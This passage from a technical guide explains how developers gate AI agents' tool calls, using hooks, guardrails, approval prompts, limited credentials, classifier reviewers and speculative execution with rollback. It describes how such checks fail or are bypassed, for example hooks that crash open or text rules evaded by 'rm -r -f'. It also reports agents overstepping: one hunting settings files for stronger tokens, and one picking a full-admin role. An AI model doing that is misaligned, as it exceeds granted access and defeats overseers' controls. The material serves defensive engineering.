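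| Mechanism | Covers every path? | Decides before the effect? | No action if it fails or stays silent? | Blocking control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reason | no, a program can ignore it | no, it decides nothing | no | no |
| Asynchronous filter | only text sent through it | no, the text is already out | no, the text keeps flowing | no |
| Log monitor | only what the software logs | no | no | no |
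| Stop button | yes, if it halts every tool | only if someone presses it in time | no, the run continues until someone does | no |
| Approval prompt | only if no setting skips it | yes | yes, if no answer counts as a refusal | yes, if set up this way |
| Permission that the tool's credentials lack | yes, if the agent can't get other credentials | yes | yes, the service refuses by default | yes |

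A stop button lets tool calls go ahead unless a person intervenes, whereas an approval prompt holds a call until a person approves it. If that person is away, a run with only a stop button keeps making payments.

The first four are still worth having. A log monitor can't prevent the payments it reports, but it might reveal that an assistant has been paying one supplier twice a month, which the developer can then fix.

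### Rules and hooks

The simplest check compares the arguments with records that the model can't change. For a payment, the program looks up the invoice and the supplier's record, then checks that the account and the amount match. This catches a wrong account number before any money is sent. An even better design is for the tool to accept only an invoice number from the model and let the program fill in the account and amount, so that the model has no chance to write the wrong account number.

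A policy check applies rules about what the agent may do, such as a spending limit or a list of forbidden commands. When two rules cover the same command, the result depends on which one takes precedence. Docker says that in its agent software, a rule that allows a command takes precedence over a rule that requires confirmation. Anthropic says its Agent SDK checks the confirmation rules first. Suppose a developer allows all `git` commands but requires confirmation for `git push`, which sends code to another server. Docker's software would run the push without confirmation, while the SDK would request confirmation first.

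Rules that match text are also easy to get around by accident. In an example from Anthropic, a script blocks any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but the equivalent `rm -r -f` doesn't match. Similarly, a file-path rule in the Agent SDK can stop the agent's file tools and some shell commands from writing to a protected folder, but it doesn't stop a script that opens the files itself.

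That script is an example of a hook, a piece of the developer's own code that the agent software runs at a fixed point. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a pre-tool hook works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call.
2. Before running the tool, Claude Code passes the call to the hook as JSON.
3. The hook examines the arguments and can return "deny".
4. If it does, Claude Code blocks the call and the agent carries on without it.

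The SDK runs the pre-tool hook first, then checks the rules and the permission mode, and runs the developer's approval callback, `canUseTool`, last. If an earlier step approves a call, the SDK never runs the callback. Adding the payment tool to the list of allowed tools therefore disables a payment limit written in the callback. The hook still runs for those calls, so the limit belongs in the hook.

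Hooks can fail the third condition, though. A hook reports its result partly through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, and Anthropic reserves code 2 for blocking. Most scripts that crash return 1, which Claude Code treats as a non-blocking error and goes ahead with the action, according to official documentation quoted by The Prompt Shelf. So if a typing error crashes a hook meant to refuse every payment over 5,000, all of those payments might go through. Recent versions have a setting, `onFailure`, that makes a failed hook block the action instead.

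Other software offers the same choice under different names. Arcjet sells checks that plug into OpenAI's Agents SDK, and its *OpenAI Agents agent guard* describes a setting, `on_guard_error`, that rejects the call when the check can't run. Developers using any such software should break the check on purpose and see whether the tool still runs.

### Parallel and blocking guardrails

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, guardrails are automatic checks on an agent's input, output and tool calls. An input guardrail examines the user's request, often with a small, fast model, and raises an error if the request isn't acceptable. By default it runs in parallel with the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that in this mode the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. With `runInParallel` set to `false`, the agent doesn't start until the guardrail has finished.

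Suppose the guardrail takes 1.5 seconds, the model writes a payment call in 1 second and the bank accepts the payment in 0.2 seconds. In parallel mode, the payment goes through at 1.2 seconds, 0.3 seconds before the guardrail rejects the request. In blocking mode, the guardrail stops an unacceptable request before it reaches the agent, but every acceptable payment takes 2.7 seconds instead of 1.2.

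There is a compromise. The model and the guardrail can start together, as long as the tool waits for both. If the guardrail takes c seconds and the model takes g seconds to write the call, the tool can start at

| Arrangement | Tool starts at | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | g | 1.0 s |
| Blocking | c + g | 2.5 s |
| Parallel, but the tool waits | max(c, g) | 1.5 s |

The third arrangement adds half a second of delay in this example, and none when the guardrail is faster than the model. It may waste some tokens on a request that the guardrail rejects, but it won't make the payment. A developer could build it by making the tool's own check wait for the guardrail's result.

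An input guardrail can't detect a wrong account number in any of these arrangements, since the user's request was fine. For that, the SDK has tool guardrails, which run before and after a particular tool and can reject the call. They cover only functions that the developer has defined as tools, not tools hosted by OpenAI or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying code changes. Agent-level guardrails also have gaps, since input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

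OpenAI's sample code shows how easily a blocking guardrail can fail open. In the TypeScript version, a guardrail against homework questions blocks a request only if the checking model's answer is exactly `true`. If that model returned nothing, the request would pass. This hardly matters for homework, but a payment check should let the payment proceed only on an explicit "yes".

In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, the setting `block_on_tool_violations` has a misleading name. According to OpenAI, the library rejects a tool call that violates a guardrail even when the setting is `False`, the default, but lets the agent continue and explain the problem. Setting it to `True` halts the whole run.

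### Credentials that can't do the harm

A tool needs credentials, such as a password or an access token, to act on another service. If the credentials don't permit an action, the service refuses it, regardless of what the model wrote or whether any hooks have crashed.

For the office assistant, the developer could ask the bank for a token that can pay only registered suppliers, and no more than 5,000 a day. The developer should keep this token inside the payment tool, because if it is in a file the assistant's shell can read, the assistant can call the bank directly and skip every other check.

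A limited credential protects only as long as the agent can't find or create a stronger one. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error mid-task and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a request for read-only access to billing, for which Claude chose a role with full administrative control before an automated check stopped it.

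Some services don't offer a narrow enough permission. OpenAI's older Dropbox connectors require read-only permissions, but most of the Gmail tools it lists require `gmail.modify`, which allows changes, even though all of them only read or search. A developer who wants an assistant that can read email but not alter it would have to rely on the list of tools, because the token would still allow changes.

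Even a narrow token allows a wrong payment that is within its limits. If 4417 and 4471 both belong to registered suppliers, the bank will pay either.

### Pausing for a person

When a tool needs approval in OpenAI's Agents SDK, the run stops before the tool starts. The program receives a list of the waiting calls and a record of the run's state. Someone approves or rejects each call, and the program resumes the run from that record. The program can store the record and resume hours later. The procedure is the same with streaming, except that the program should wait for the stream to finish before it checks for waiting calls.

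The sample code in *Guardrails and human review* prints the name of each waiting tool and then immediately approves it without human input. This is meant to show the mechanism, but a developer who copies it gets a pause in which nobody reviews the call. The code also doesn't print the arguments, so a reviewer who saw "Approval required: cancel_order" wouldn't know which order the agent was about to cancel.

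For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it, and blocking the action if the review times out. Both rules suit payments equally well.

### Approving exactly what will run

A person who approves a call approves a particular effect. If the arguments change afterwards, nobody has approved the new effect.

Suppose a manager approves a payment of 1,250 to Northgate Supplies. The payment fails because the bank's server is busy, so the model writes the call again, but with an amount of 12,500. If the program recorded only that the manager had approved the `pay_supplier` tool for this run, it sends ten times the approved amount.

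A call's effect can also change while its arguments stay the same. Suppose the call contains only an invoice number, and the tool looks up the supplier's account when it runs. The manager approves at 10:00, someone edits the supplier's record at 10:10, and the tool pays the new account at 10:20. Similarly, the command `python cleanup.py` contains only the file's name, so another process could rewrite the file after a person approves the command but before it runs.

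The program can prevent both problems in five steps:

1. Look up everything the effect depends on, such as the account number, before asking for approval.
2. Write the tool's name and all the resulting arguments as one text in a fixed format.
3. Compute a cryptographic hash of the text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
4. Show the person the details from that same text, and store the approval with the hash and an expiry time.
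5. Immediately before the effect, compute the hash again from the arguments about to go out, and refuse if it doesn't match.

The last step needs only a few lines:

```
def send_payment(call, approval_id):
    approval = take_once(approval_id)
    if approval is None or approval.hash != hash_of(call):
        raise Refused("no approval for this exact payment")
    return bank.pay(call)
```

The function `take_once` returns the approval and deletes it in a single operation, so two processes can't both use it. It returns nothing if the approval is missing or has expired. The payment must use the exact values in `call`, because if `bank.pay` looks up the account again, the 10:10 edit will still take effect.

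For the script, the approved text has to include the file's contents, or the program has to run a copy that nobody can change.

### Tools that the provider runs

All these checks require the call to pass through the developer's program. When the provider runs the tool, the call can take effect before the program receives the end of the response, so the developer has to set the limits in the request.

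Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. When a developer includes a remote MCP server in a request to OpenAI's Responses API, the API fetches the server's list of tools. If the model calls a tool, the API itself contacts the server and gives the result to the model. A single response can contain several such calls.

By default, the API asks for approval before it shares any data with the server. It returns an item of type `mcp_approval_request` with the tool's name and arguments, and makes the call only after the program sends its approval in a new request. Each approval covers one call. The parameter `require_approval` can turn off the approval requirement for some or all tools, and `allowed_tools` limits which tools the model receives.

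OpenAI's quickstart example sets `require_approval` to `"never"`, which is reasonable for the public, read-only documentation server it connects to. If a developer copies the request and changes only the server address to a payment service's, payments go through without approval.

Anthropic's two interfaces for remote tools differ in how they let a developer stop a call before it takes effect. For the Messages API, Anthropic's *MCP connector* describes settings to enable or disable each tool, but none to approve individual calls. If the developer wants a person to confirm changes, Anthropic recommends disabling tools that write or delete. The developer can then offer the same operation as a client-run tool, with the checks in their own program.

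Disabling a dangerous tool by name can fail without warning. All of a server's tools are enabled by default, so if the developer misspells a name in the list of disabled tools, that tool stays on and the API returns no error. The same happens if the server's operator renames the tool. Disabling everything and enabling a few tools by name is safer, because a misspelling then leaves a harmless tool off.

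Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs whole agents on Anthropic's servers, does have approval for each call. Anthropic's *Permission policies* lists three settings:

- `always_allow` runs the tool without asking. This is the default for the built-in tools, which include a shell.
- `always_ask` pauses the session until the developer's program allows or denies the call, however long that takes. This is the default for remote MCP tools.
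- `auto` has the server judge each call. It runs calls that it considers safe and denies those it considers high-risk, and the developer's program can't override a denial. If the server reaches no conclusion, the session waits for approval.

Under `auto`, the server treats any user message the program sends as evidence of what the developer wants. If the program forwards messages from the public, a stranger can therefore write one that causes the server to allow a call. Anthropic advises using `always_ask` for any tool that the public shouldn't run without review.

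Approving a remote call doesn't guarantee what it will do, because the server's operator can change a tool's behavior without changing its name or arguments. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps the list of tools and their descriptions from changing during a conversation, but it can't control what the server does with a call. To guard against this with payments, a developer can only choose a trustworthy operator and give it a limited token.

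### How often people and classifiers miss dangerous calls

Approval prompts depend on people reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

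A classifier can review tool calls in place of a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither can persuade it. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks a call, a second stage reasons about the call before deciding. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But with the second stage added, the share of real dangerous actions that the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

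The results vary enormously from test to test:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, swapped-in command | 1,053 | 86.4% |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Auto mode, invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, real cases where an agent went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, outside test | 142 | 81.0% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The last row comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, such as cleaning up old branches in a code repository or restarting a service. Another model, Claude Opus, judged which actions were dangerous, and people did some checking.

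Part of the 81% comes from a failure of the first condition. Auto mode allows file edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, and Machine Heart reports that many risky changes were made this way. The published rates imply that 51 of the 142 dangerous actions never reached the classifier. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 that did reach it, or 70.3%.

Ambiguity seems to explain much of the rest. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the repository's history. The paid testers' prompts contained plainly dangerous commands, which are much easier to judge.

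The classifier would also be poorly suited to checking the payment to 4471. It doesn't receive tool results, so it can't distinguish an account number copied from the supplier's record from one the assistant made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because tool results can contain planted instructions.

Retries can weaken any approver that makes mistakes. When auto mode denies a call, the agent may try another approach, and after three denials in a row the user takes over. If an agent tried three versions of the same dangerous action and the classifier missed each with an independent probability of 17%, at least one would get through with probability

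$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%.$$

The real figure is probably much lower, because the agent usually tries something safer and the classifier will tend to give similar calls the same verdict. For payments, a program should still send the request to a person if the agent repeats it after the first denial.

### Fewer prompts

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved. It let 116 through, and the testers blocked only 6 of those, so adding a tester's approval to every call would have caught about 5% of auto mode's misses. Every user would have to answer dozens of prompts a day for that small gain.

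Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic says that 62% of Claude Code's users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that confirming every call makes remote tools unusable for continuous work, and asks for an "always allow" button. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

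This is a strong case against asking for approval every time, but the evidence has limits. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. An accountant who has to answer for each payment might read more carefully, and Anthropic didn't test that. Anthropic also sells the product that benefits from the result. It reports that among sessions flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

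Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it doesn't claim that its classifier can replace careful review. Its data also suggest that people review better when a request merits their attention. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They are evidently reading the plans, although the higher rejection rate may simply reflect that a plan gives them more to disagree with.

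The software should ask a person for approval rarely, and only about decisions where the person knows something the software doesn't. A manager can't usefully approve 200 routine payments a day, but can probably say whether Northgate Supplies changed its bank account last week.

### A payment through the whole gate

The user asks the office assistant to pay Northgate's latest invoice, and the model writes a tool call with the supplier's name, the last digits of the account number and the amount. The times below are assumptions for a small company's system. Anthropic doesn't publish timings for its classifier, so the automated approver's times are guesses.

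| Check | Added time | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete call and normal stop reason | under 1 ms | a call without an amount |
| Comparison with the invoice and supplier record | 40 ms | the account ending 4471, or 12,500 instead of 1,250 |
| Policy: user's rights, daily total, known supplier | 10 ms | a payment by someone without authority |
| Automated approver | 0.5 s, plus 3 s if its first stage objects | a payment that the user didn't ask for |
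| A person, in selected cases | 30 s, plus the wait for an answer | a fraudulent change of account |
| Match with the approved call | under 1 ms | arguments that changed after approval |
| Limits on the bank token | none, part of the payment itself | anything above the daily cap |

If the first stage of the approver objects to 8.5% of legitimate payments, as it did to harmless calls in Anthropic's test, the automatic checks take an average of

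$$0.05 + 0.5 + 0.085 \times 3 \approx 0.8 \text{ seconds}.$$

The approver accounts for nearly all of this time. The comparison with the supplier's record takes a twentieth of the time and is the only automatic check likely to catch the wrong account, so it should run first. If it does, the call with 4471 fails after about 40 milliseconds, and the program returns the reason to the model.

The manager reviews a payment only if it is the first to that supplier, the supplier's account has changed in the past month, the amount exceeds 2,000, or the approver still flags it after its second stage. If 20 of 200 daily payments meet at least one of these conditions and each review takes 30 seconds, the manager spends 10 minutes a day on approvals instead of the 100 needed to review every payment. If the manager doesn't answer by the end of the day, the approval request expires and the company pays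 the invoice late.

The payment tool runs every check except the bank's own, and only it holds the bank token. If the developer put those checks in the agent's main loop instead, a second agent or a shell command might reach the bank without going through them.

To test the gate, the developer replaces the bank with a stub that counts payments, then breaks one check at a time, for example by taking the supplier database offline, letting the approver time out, or making the approval store return an error. The stub should count zero payments in each of these cases and one when everything works. The gate still checks each call separately, so it can allow a series of calls that are acceptable individually but harmful together, such as deleting a file before its replacement is safe.

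## Running tools early and undoing the wrong runs

Every check in the payment gate runs only after the model has written the call. Speculative execution starts a tool before the main model has written the call for it. A small, fast model or a set of rules predicts the next call, and the software around the main model (the runtime) runs it immediately. When the main model has finished writing, the runtime compares the two calls. If they match, the result is ready or nearly ready. If they don't, the runtime throws the result away and runs the main model's call.

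Unlike partial execution, running predicted tool calls can trigger one that the main model never writes, so the runtime must identify in advance which calls are acceptable to run by mistake.

### Output commit

Designers of distributed systems faced this problem long before language models existed. When one computer in a group crashes, the others may hold messages that it no longer has any record of sending, so the group returns to an earlier state in which all their records are consistent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides the methods into two families. Checkpoint-based methods rely only on saved copies of the state, while log-based methods also record unpredictable events so that a recovering program can replay them.

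Either way, the group can restore only its own state, so it can't undo outside effects such as a printed page. Before the system sends anything to the outside world, it has to make sure that it will never need to return to a state from before the message. Engineers call this the output commit problem, and solving it usually delays the message.

For the office assistant, temporary files and stored search results are inside the boundary, while the bank and anyone who receives an email are outside it. The runtime can run guessed actions freely inside the boundary as long as it holds back any that would cross it.

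### What may run early

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, turns this into an admissibility rule. A call may run early only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no side effects. Lookups and plain text generation qualify.
- Running it wrongly and then correctly leaves the same final state as running it correctly once. An example is a write to a fixed record, where the correct value replaces the wrong one.
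- Its effect stays in a staging area, such as a drafts folder or an uncommitted database transaction, until the runtime has confirmed the guess.

All other calls have to wait, however large the expected gain.

The second condition does not allow every idempotent call to run early. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPECMEM* that idempotency is the wrong test, because deleting the wrong file is a loss even though deleting it twice leaves the same state as deleting it once. This objection doesn't apply to Fareed's wording, because deleting the right file afterwards doesn't bring the wrong one back, so the final state differs.

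The condition has another gap, though, because it relies on a correct run following the wrong one. If the runtime writes a guessed phone number into a customer's record and the main model then makes no tool call, nothing replaces the guess. Somebody may also read the wrong number before it is corrected. For predicted tool calls, it would be safer to allow only the first and third conditions, or to save the old value and restore it.

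### Guessing the next call

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) pairs a slow "actor", whose output counts, with a fast "speculator". While the actor works on a step, the speculator guesses the outcome, and the runtime launches the call that would follow from it. In an online shop, for example, the speculator can guess that a customer wants to return an item, and the runtime can check whether it is eligible before the customer has finished asking.

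The speculator predicted up to 55% of next actions correctly, and the time taken fell by up to 20%. According to Ye and colleagues, the simple version of the method can't cut the time by more than half, because it predicts only one step ahead and makes no new prediction while a correctly predicted call is still running. At best, every second call overlaps with the one before.

The runtime can also launch several guesses at once. If each of k guesses is right with probability p, and the guesses are independent, at least one is right with probability

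$$p(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

When p is 0.5, three guesses raise the chance of a hit to 87.5%. But if the three calls are different, at least two are always wrong, so wrong runs are part of normal operation.

Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, describe a version that a developer can add without the provider's help. The program sends the same prompt to the main model and to a small one, and starts whatever tool the small one requests. Let G be the main model's writing time, g the small model's, T the tool's running time and a the share of correct guesses. The speed-up is then

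$$S = \frac{G+T}{a\,\max(G,\; g+T) + (1-a)(G+T)}.$$

S always stays below 2 and, as with partial execution, the gain is largest when the writing and the tool take about equally long.

Nichols and colleagues' second design requires changes to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. An engine normally drops a conversation from its working batch at each tool call and has to process the prompt again when the result arrives. If the program has already sent the result of the guessed call to the engine, the conversation can stay in the batch and the model can continue. This raised output by up to 196 tokens a second when 32 agents shared a server. In both designs, they speculate only on tools that need few resources and keep no state.

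A voice assistant can start guessing which tools to run even earlier, while the user is still talking. In *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for an Android phone. Its predictor is a set of rules, because a language model on the phone would probably be too slow to finish before the user stops speaking. The predictor checks the transcript after the first six words, after every five more, and whenever the speaker pauses for over 300 milliseconds. It then splits the text into clauses, so a request for the weather in Boston and for nearby restaurants starts two web searches.

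The median wait between the end of the user's speech and the first sound of the answer fell from 5.79 seconds to 4.60, while the mean fell less, from 6.69 to 5.99. A simpler variant had a similar mean, 6.17 seconds, but a median of 5.72, so the median probably makes the full version look better than it is. The tests used 146 utterances, 24 of which contained corrections, retractions or changes of topic. On those 24, the predictor started 21 searches and the assistant used none of the results. No alarm or calendar entry changed, because only searches could run early.

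### A hundred predicted calls

Suppose the main model takes 4 seconds to write a call, the small model takes 0.5 seconds to guess it, and the tool runs for 2 seconds. After a correct guess, the tool finishes at 2.5 seconds, while the main model is still writing, so the step takes 4 seconds instead of 6. If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the total is

$$90 \times 4 + 10 \times 6 = 420 \text{ seconds},$$

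compared with 600 without guessing. That saves 180 seconds and is a speed-up of 1.43.

If the calls are searches, the 180 seconds saved are worth paying for ten useless queries, but if they are payments, the same saving comes with ten transfers to the wrong account or for the wrong amount. A gate that makes payments wait prevents those transfers but loses the 180 seconds, which is 18 seconds for each wrong transfer prevented.

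Weighing expected gain against expected cost wouldn't reliably catch this. Fareed calculates the expected value of an early run as

$$EV = P\,V - (1-P)\,C,$$

where P is the chance that the guess is right, V the value of the time saved and C the cost of the model calls that a wrong guess wastes. For an analyst paid $100 an hour, 2 seconds are worth about 5.6 cents. If a wasted run costs 1 cent, the expected value is

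$$0.9 \times 5.6 - 0.1 \times 1 \approx 4.9 \text{ cents}.$$

Fareed's strictest setting requires only that this exceed C, which is 1 cent, so the payment would pass. The formula includes the wasted tokens but not the 1,250 that went to the wrong supplier. Fareed therefore runs the formula only on calls that have passed the admissibility rule.

A developer could instead add the harm of a wrong run to C. In this example, early payment would then be worthwhile only if a mistake cost less than about 49 cents, so this version also rules out real payments. It might allow some harmless calls that Fareed's rule forbids, such as posting "working on it" in a team chat. A flat ban still seems the better default, because the developer would have to estimate both the harm and the success rate, and Fareed describes the success rate as hard to estimate and liable to change. If either estimate were too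 optimistic, the system could send money early.

Splitting the tool in two recovers most of the lost time. Suppose looking up the supplier and creating a draft transfer take 1.5 of the 2 seconds, and the bank deletes the draft unless the program confirms it. The program can do both steps early and send the money only after the main model has written the same call and the payment has passed its checks.

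| Design | Time saved | What ten wrong guesses leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Searches run early | 180 s | ten useless queries |
| Payments run early | 180 s | ten wrong transfers |
| Payments wait | 0 s | nothing |
| Payment drafted early, sent after confirmation | 135 s | ten drafts to discard |

### Confident guesses can still be wrong

A predictor's high confidence is not enough to justify running a risky call early, as SPECMEM shows. It stores each user's past tool calls and offers the most similar one as a draft of the next. As in SchemaFill, the main model keeps the draft up to the first wrong token. Suppose a user looked up Google's share price yesterday and wants Apple's today. The old call matches 17 of the 28 tokens of the new one, so the model has to write only the rest, but running the old call would fetch the wrong price. With such drafts, models wrote calls up to 1.74 times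 as fast.

The same draft is useless as a call to run because it names the wrong company, although it is otherwise nearly identical to the right call. If the tool bought shares, running it would be an expensive mistake. On recorded calls, Song and colleagues found wrong drafts whose requests had a similarity of up to 0.9995 to the new request, where 1 is identical. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, the runtime would still have run between 33% and 60% of the wrong drafts.

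SPECMEM's side-effect gate relies on a flag for each tool, `safe_to_speculate`, regardless of confidence. The runtime holds any call to an unflagged tool until the main model has confirmed it. To compare policies, Song and colleagues simulated streams of 400 calls, 45% of them to tools with irreversible effects, such as moving money or deleting data. They gave each of these tools a severity from 1 to 10 and added up the severities of all the wrong runs.

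| Policy | Wrong irreversible runs | Total severity | Harmless early runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every draft | 124 | 800 | 255 |
| Run unsafe drafts only at a similarity above 0.7 | 40 | 255 | 244 |
| Never run unsafe drafts early | 0 | 0 | 214 |

Song and colleagues point out that the zeros in the last row hold by construction. The more informative figure is the 41 correct drafts that the gate delayed, which are 16% of the early runs that would have done no harm.

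That trade-off depends heavily on the predictor. In the simulation, the draft was always the user's last call to the same tool, and about three quarters of the unsafe drafts were wrong. With a better predictor, the gate delays more correct calls and prevents fewer bad ones. In the payment example, it delays 90 correct calls to stop ten wrong ones. The researchers also set the severity scores by their own judgement, although the policies rank the same under a plain count of errors.

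### Running ahead in a private copy

Allowing only read-only tools to run early would not suit coding agents, whose slowest tools are often tests and builds that write files. *TomasuLLM* describes a runtime that lets such tools run early in a copy-on-write overlay, a private view of the workspace that shares the original files and stores any changes separately. If the guess is wrong, the runtime deletes the overlay, leaving the original files unchanged.

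TomasuLLM uses two predictors. One drafts the next action, and the other guesses what that action will return, so that the first can draft the action after it without waiting. The guessed result never reaches the main model. The runtime gives the main model only results from real runs, in the order in which it asks for them, after four checks:

1. The main model has requested exactly this action.
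2. Nothing that the run read has changed since.
3. The recorded result is intact and in a standard form, without timestamps and other details that vary between runs.
4. The file changes and other recorded effects can still go into the real workspace.

In one recorded session, the runtime checked a file's syntax early, and the main model then edited that file. The second check failed, so the runtime discarded the early result and repeated the syntax check on the new version.

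The runtime never runs some calls early. These "speculation barriers" include restarts of shared services, final submissions, edits that only the predictor has proposed, and any call whose inputs or effects the runtime can't trace. The runtime also blocks network sends that it can't hold back.

TomasuLLM was 1.31 times as fast as the ordinary agent on 100 software-repair tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. On 18 very long coding sessions, it made the same progress 1.27 times as fast. Only 42% of its guesses passed the checks, but the developers put the break-even point at around 20%, so a runtime that can discard wrong runs safely doesn't need an especially good predictor.

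In a sample of 4,010 validation records from the long sessions, the developers found no case where the runtime had accepted a wrong result. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after a run had read it, and the runtime stopped all 20. The agent solved 41.7% of the repair tasks with or without early runs.

From the audit, the developers calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate of wrong acceptances is below 0.075%. The longest session had 7,677 actions, so if the runtime had run all of them early, that limit would still allow almost six wrong results. The developers also planted only the kinds of faults they had thought of, which is a limitation of any such test.

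### Stopping only before a change

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecAgent, which lets a small model take several real steps in a row. It runs reads immediately and stops at the first action that would change something. A large model then reviews this draft sequence in one pass, keeps the steps before the first bad one and replaces that one. If the draft reaches six or eight steps and contains only reads, the runtime accepts it without review.

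Suppose the small model looks up a customer, an order and the returns policy, then proposes an exchange. The customer had asked for a refund, so the large model keeps the three lookups and replaces the exchange, writing one short verdict instead of all four steps.

SpecAgent completed 86.0% of simulated airline customer service tasks, the same as the large model alone, in 41% of the time. On retail tasks, it completed 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the large model, in 54% of the time. It did worse on long business workflows, completing 10.5%, compared with 15.2% for the large model and 6.8% for the small one. A reviewer can only reject a weak model's bad steps, so the method still depends on that model proposing good ones.

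Wang and colleagues also tried reviewing more often. When the large model reviewed every draft, including those that only read data, or also held replies to the customer, tasks took 2.5 to 3 times as long and fewer succeeded. This supports their choice to stop only before a change.

Wang and colleagues' definition of a change is debatable, however. In the customer-service tests, SpecAgent sent replies to the customer without holding them, because replies don't change the database, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can't be undone. By the standard of output commit, a reply such as "your refund is on its way" has left the system, just as a refund does once it is issued. A company that has to honour such promises should hold at least the replies that make them.

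Speculative Actions, by Ye and colleagues, allows early side effects only if they are idempotent, reversible or confined to a sandbox. Wang and colleagues also ran its published code on the same tasks. According to them, however, the code runs background calls in the live environment with no read-only filter, and adds the results to the conversation without comparing the guessed customer message with the real one. It completed 72.0% of airline tasks and 48.5% of retail tasks, while the small model alone completed about 80% of each.

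Wang and colleagues didn't establish the cause, and they had adapted the code to a newer benchmark themselves, so this doesn't test the guarded design. But it shows why a reviewer should read the code that starts the tools as well as the description of the method.

### Effects that depend on earlier steps

Holding the first change helps only if the reviewer has enough information to judge it. Suppose the office assistant tries to email `summary.txt` to a supplier. It may have written the summary from a public price list or from the payroll, and a reviewer that receives only the recipient and the file name can't tell which.

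Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, state this formally. Let H be the history of a permitted task and H′ the history of a forbidden one, and let π(H) be the part of a history that a control observes. If

$$\pi(H) = \pi(H'),$$

the control has to give the same verdict on both, because its verdict depends only on what it observes. It therefore either stops the permitted email or lets the forbidden one out. A cleverer model wouldn't help, since the deciding fact isn't in its input. The control can still be safe by refusing both emails, but then nobody can send the price list.

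A filter that reads the file has more information and might recognise salaries. It could still miss a sentence such as "the company can't afford a price rise this year", which the assistant inferred from the payroll without quoting any of its figures.

Cordon therefore keeps a record of which results went into which later ones. It treats a whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all:

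1. The agent's file changes go into a private copy called shadow state. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else can.
2. Emails, messages and other external actions go into an outbox and stay there.
3. Cordon traces what each change and each message came from and compares the whole with the task's permissions.
4. If everything is acceptable, it moves the files into the real workspace and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

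Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect. With no protection, all 45 effects went through. Cordon stopped all of them, while controls modelled on existing defences, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26.

One of the 45 was a clean-up command that stayed inside an allowed folder, so a sandbox would not have blocked it. Cordon first collected the deletions in the private copy, then discarded them all because there were far more than its policy allowed. Holding changes back this way would also help when an assistant replacing a report deletes the old version before the new one exists, since neither change takes effect until both are ready.

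In five more tests, an agent made a bad change, Cordon rolled it back, and the agent resumed work. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 later checks passed.

Chen and colleagues designed the risky workflows, the imitations of other defences and Cordon's own rules, so the perfect score shows only that Cordon handles the risks it was built for. A less tidy deployment would probably contain tools that change things through channels Cordon can't intercept. Cordon either refuses to run those tools or records that they have bypassed it.

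An outbox also limits what an agent can do before its actions are committed. An email held in the outbox can't get a reply, and a held payment has no confirmation number. If the next step needs either, Cordon has to commit the work so far, which can't be rolled back afterward.

### Wrong labels

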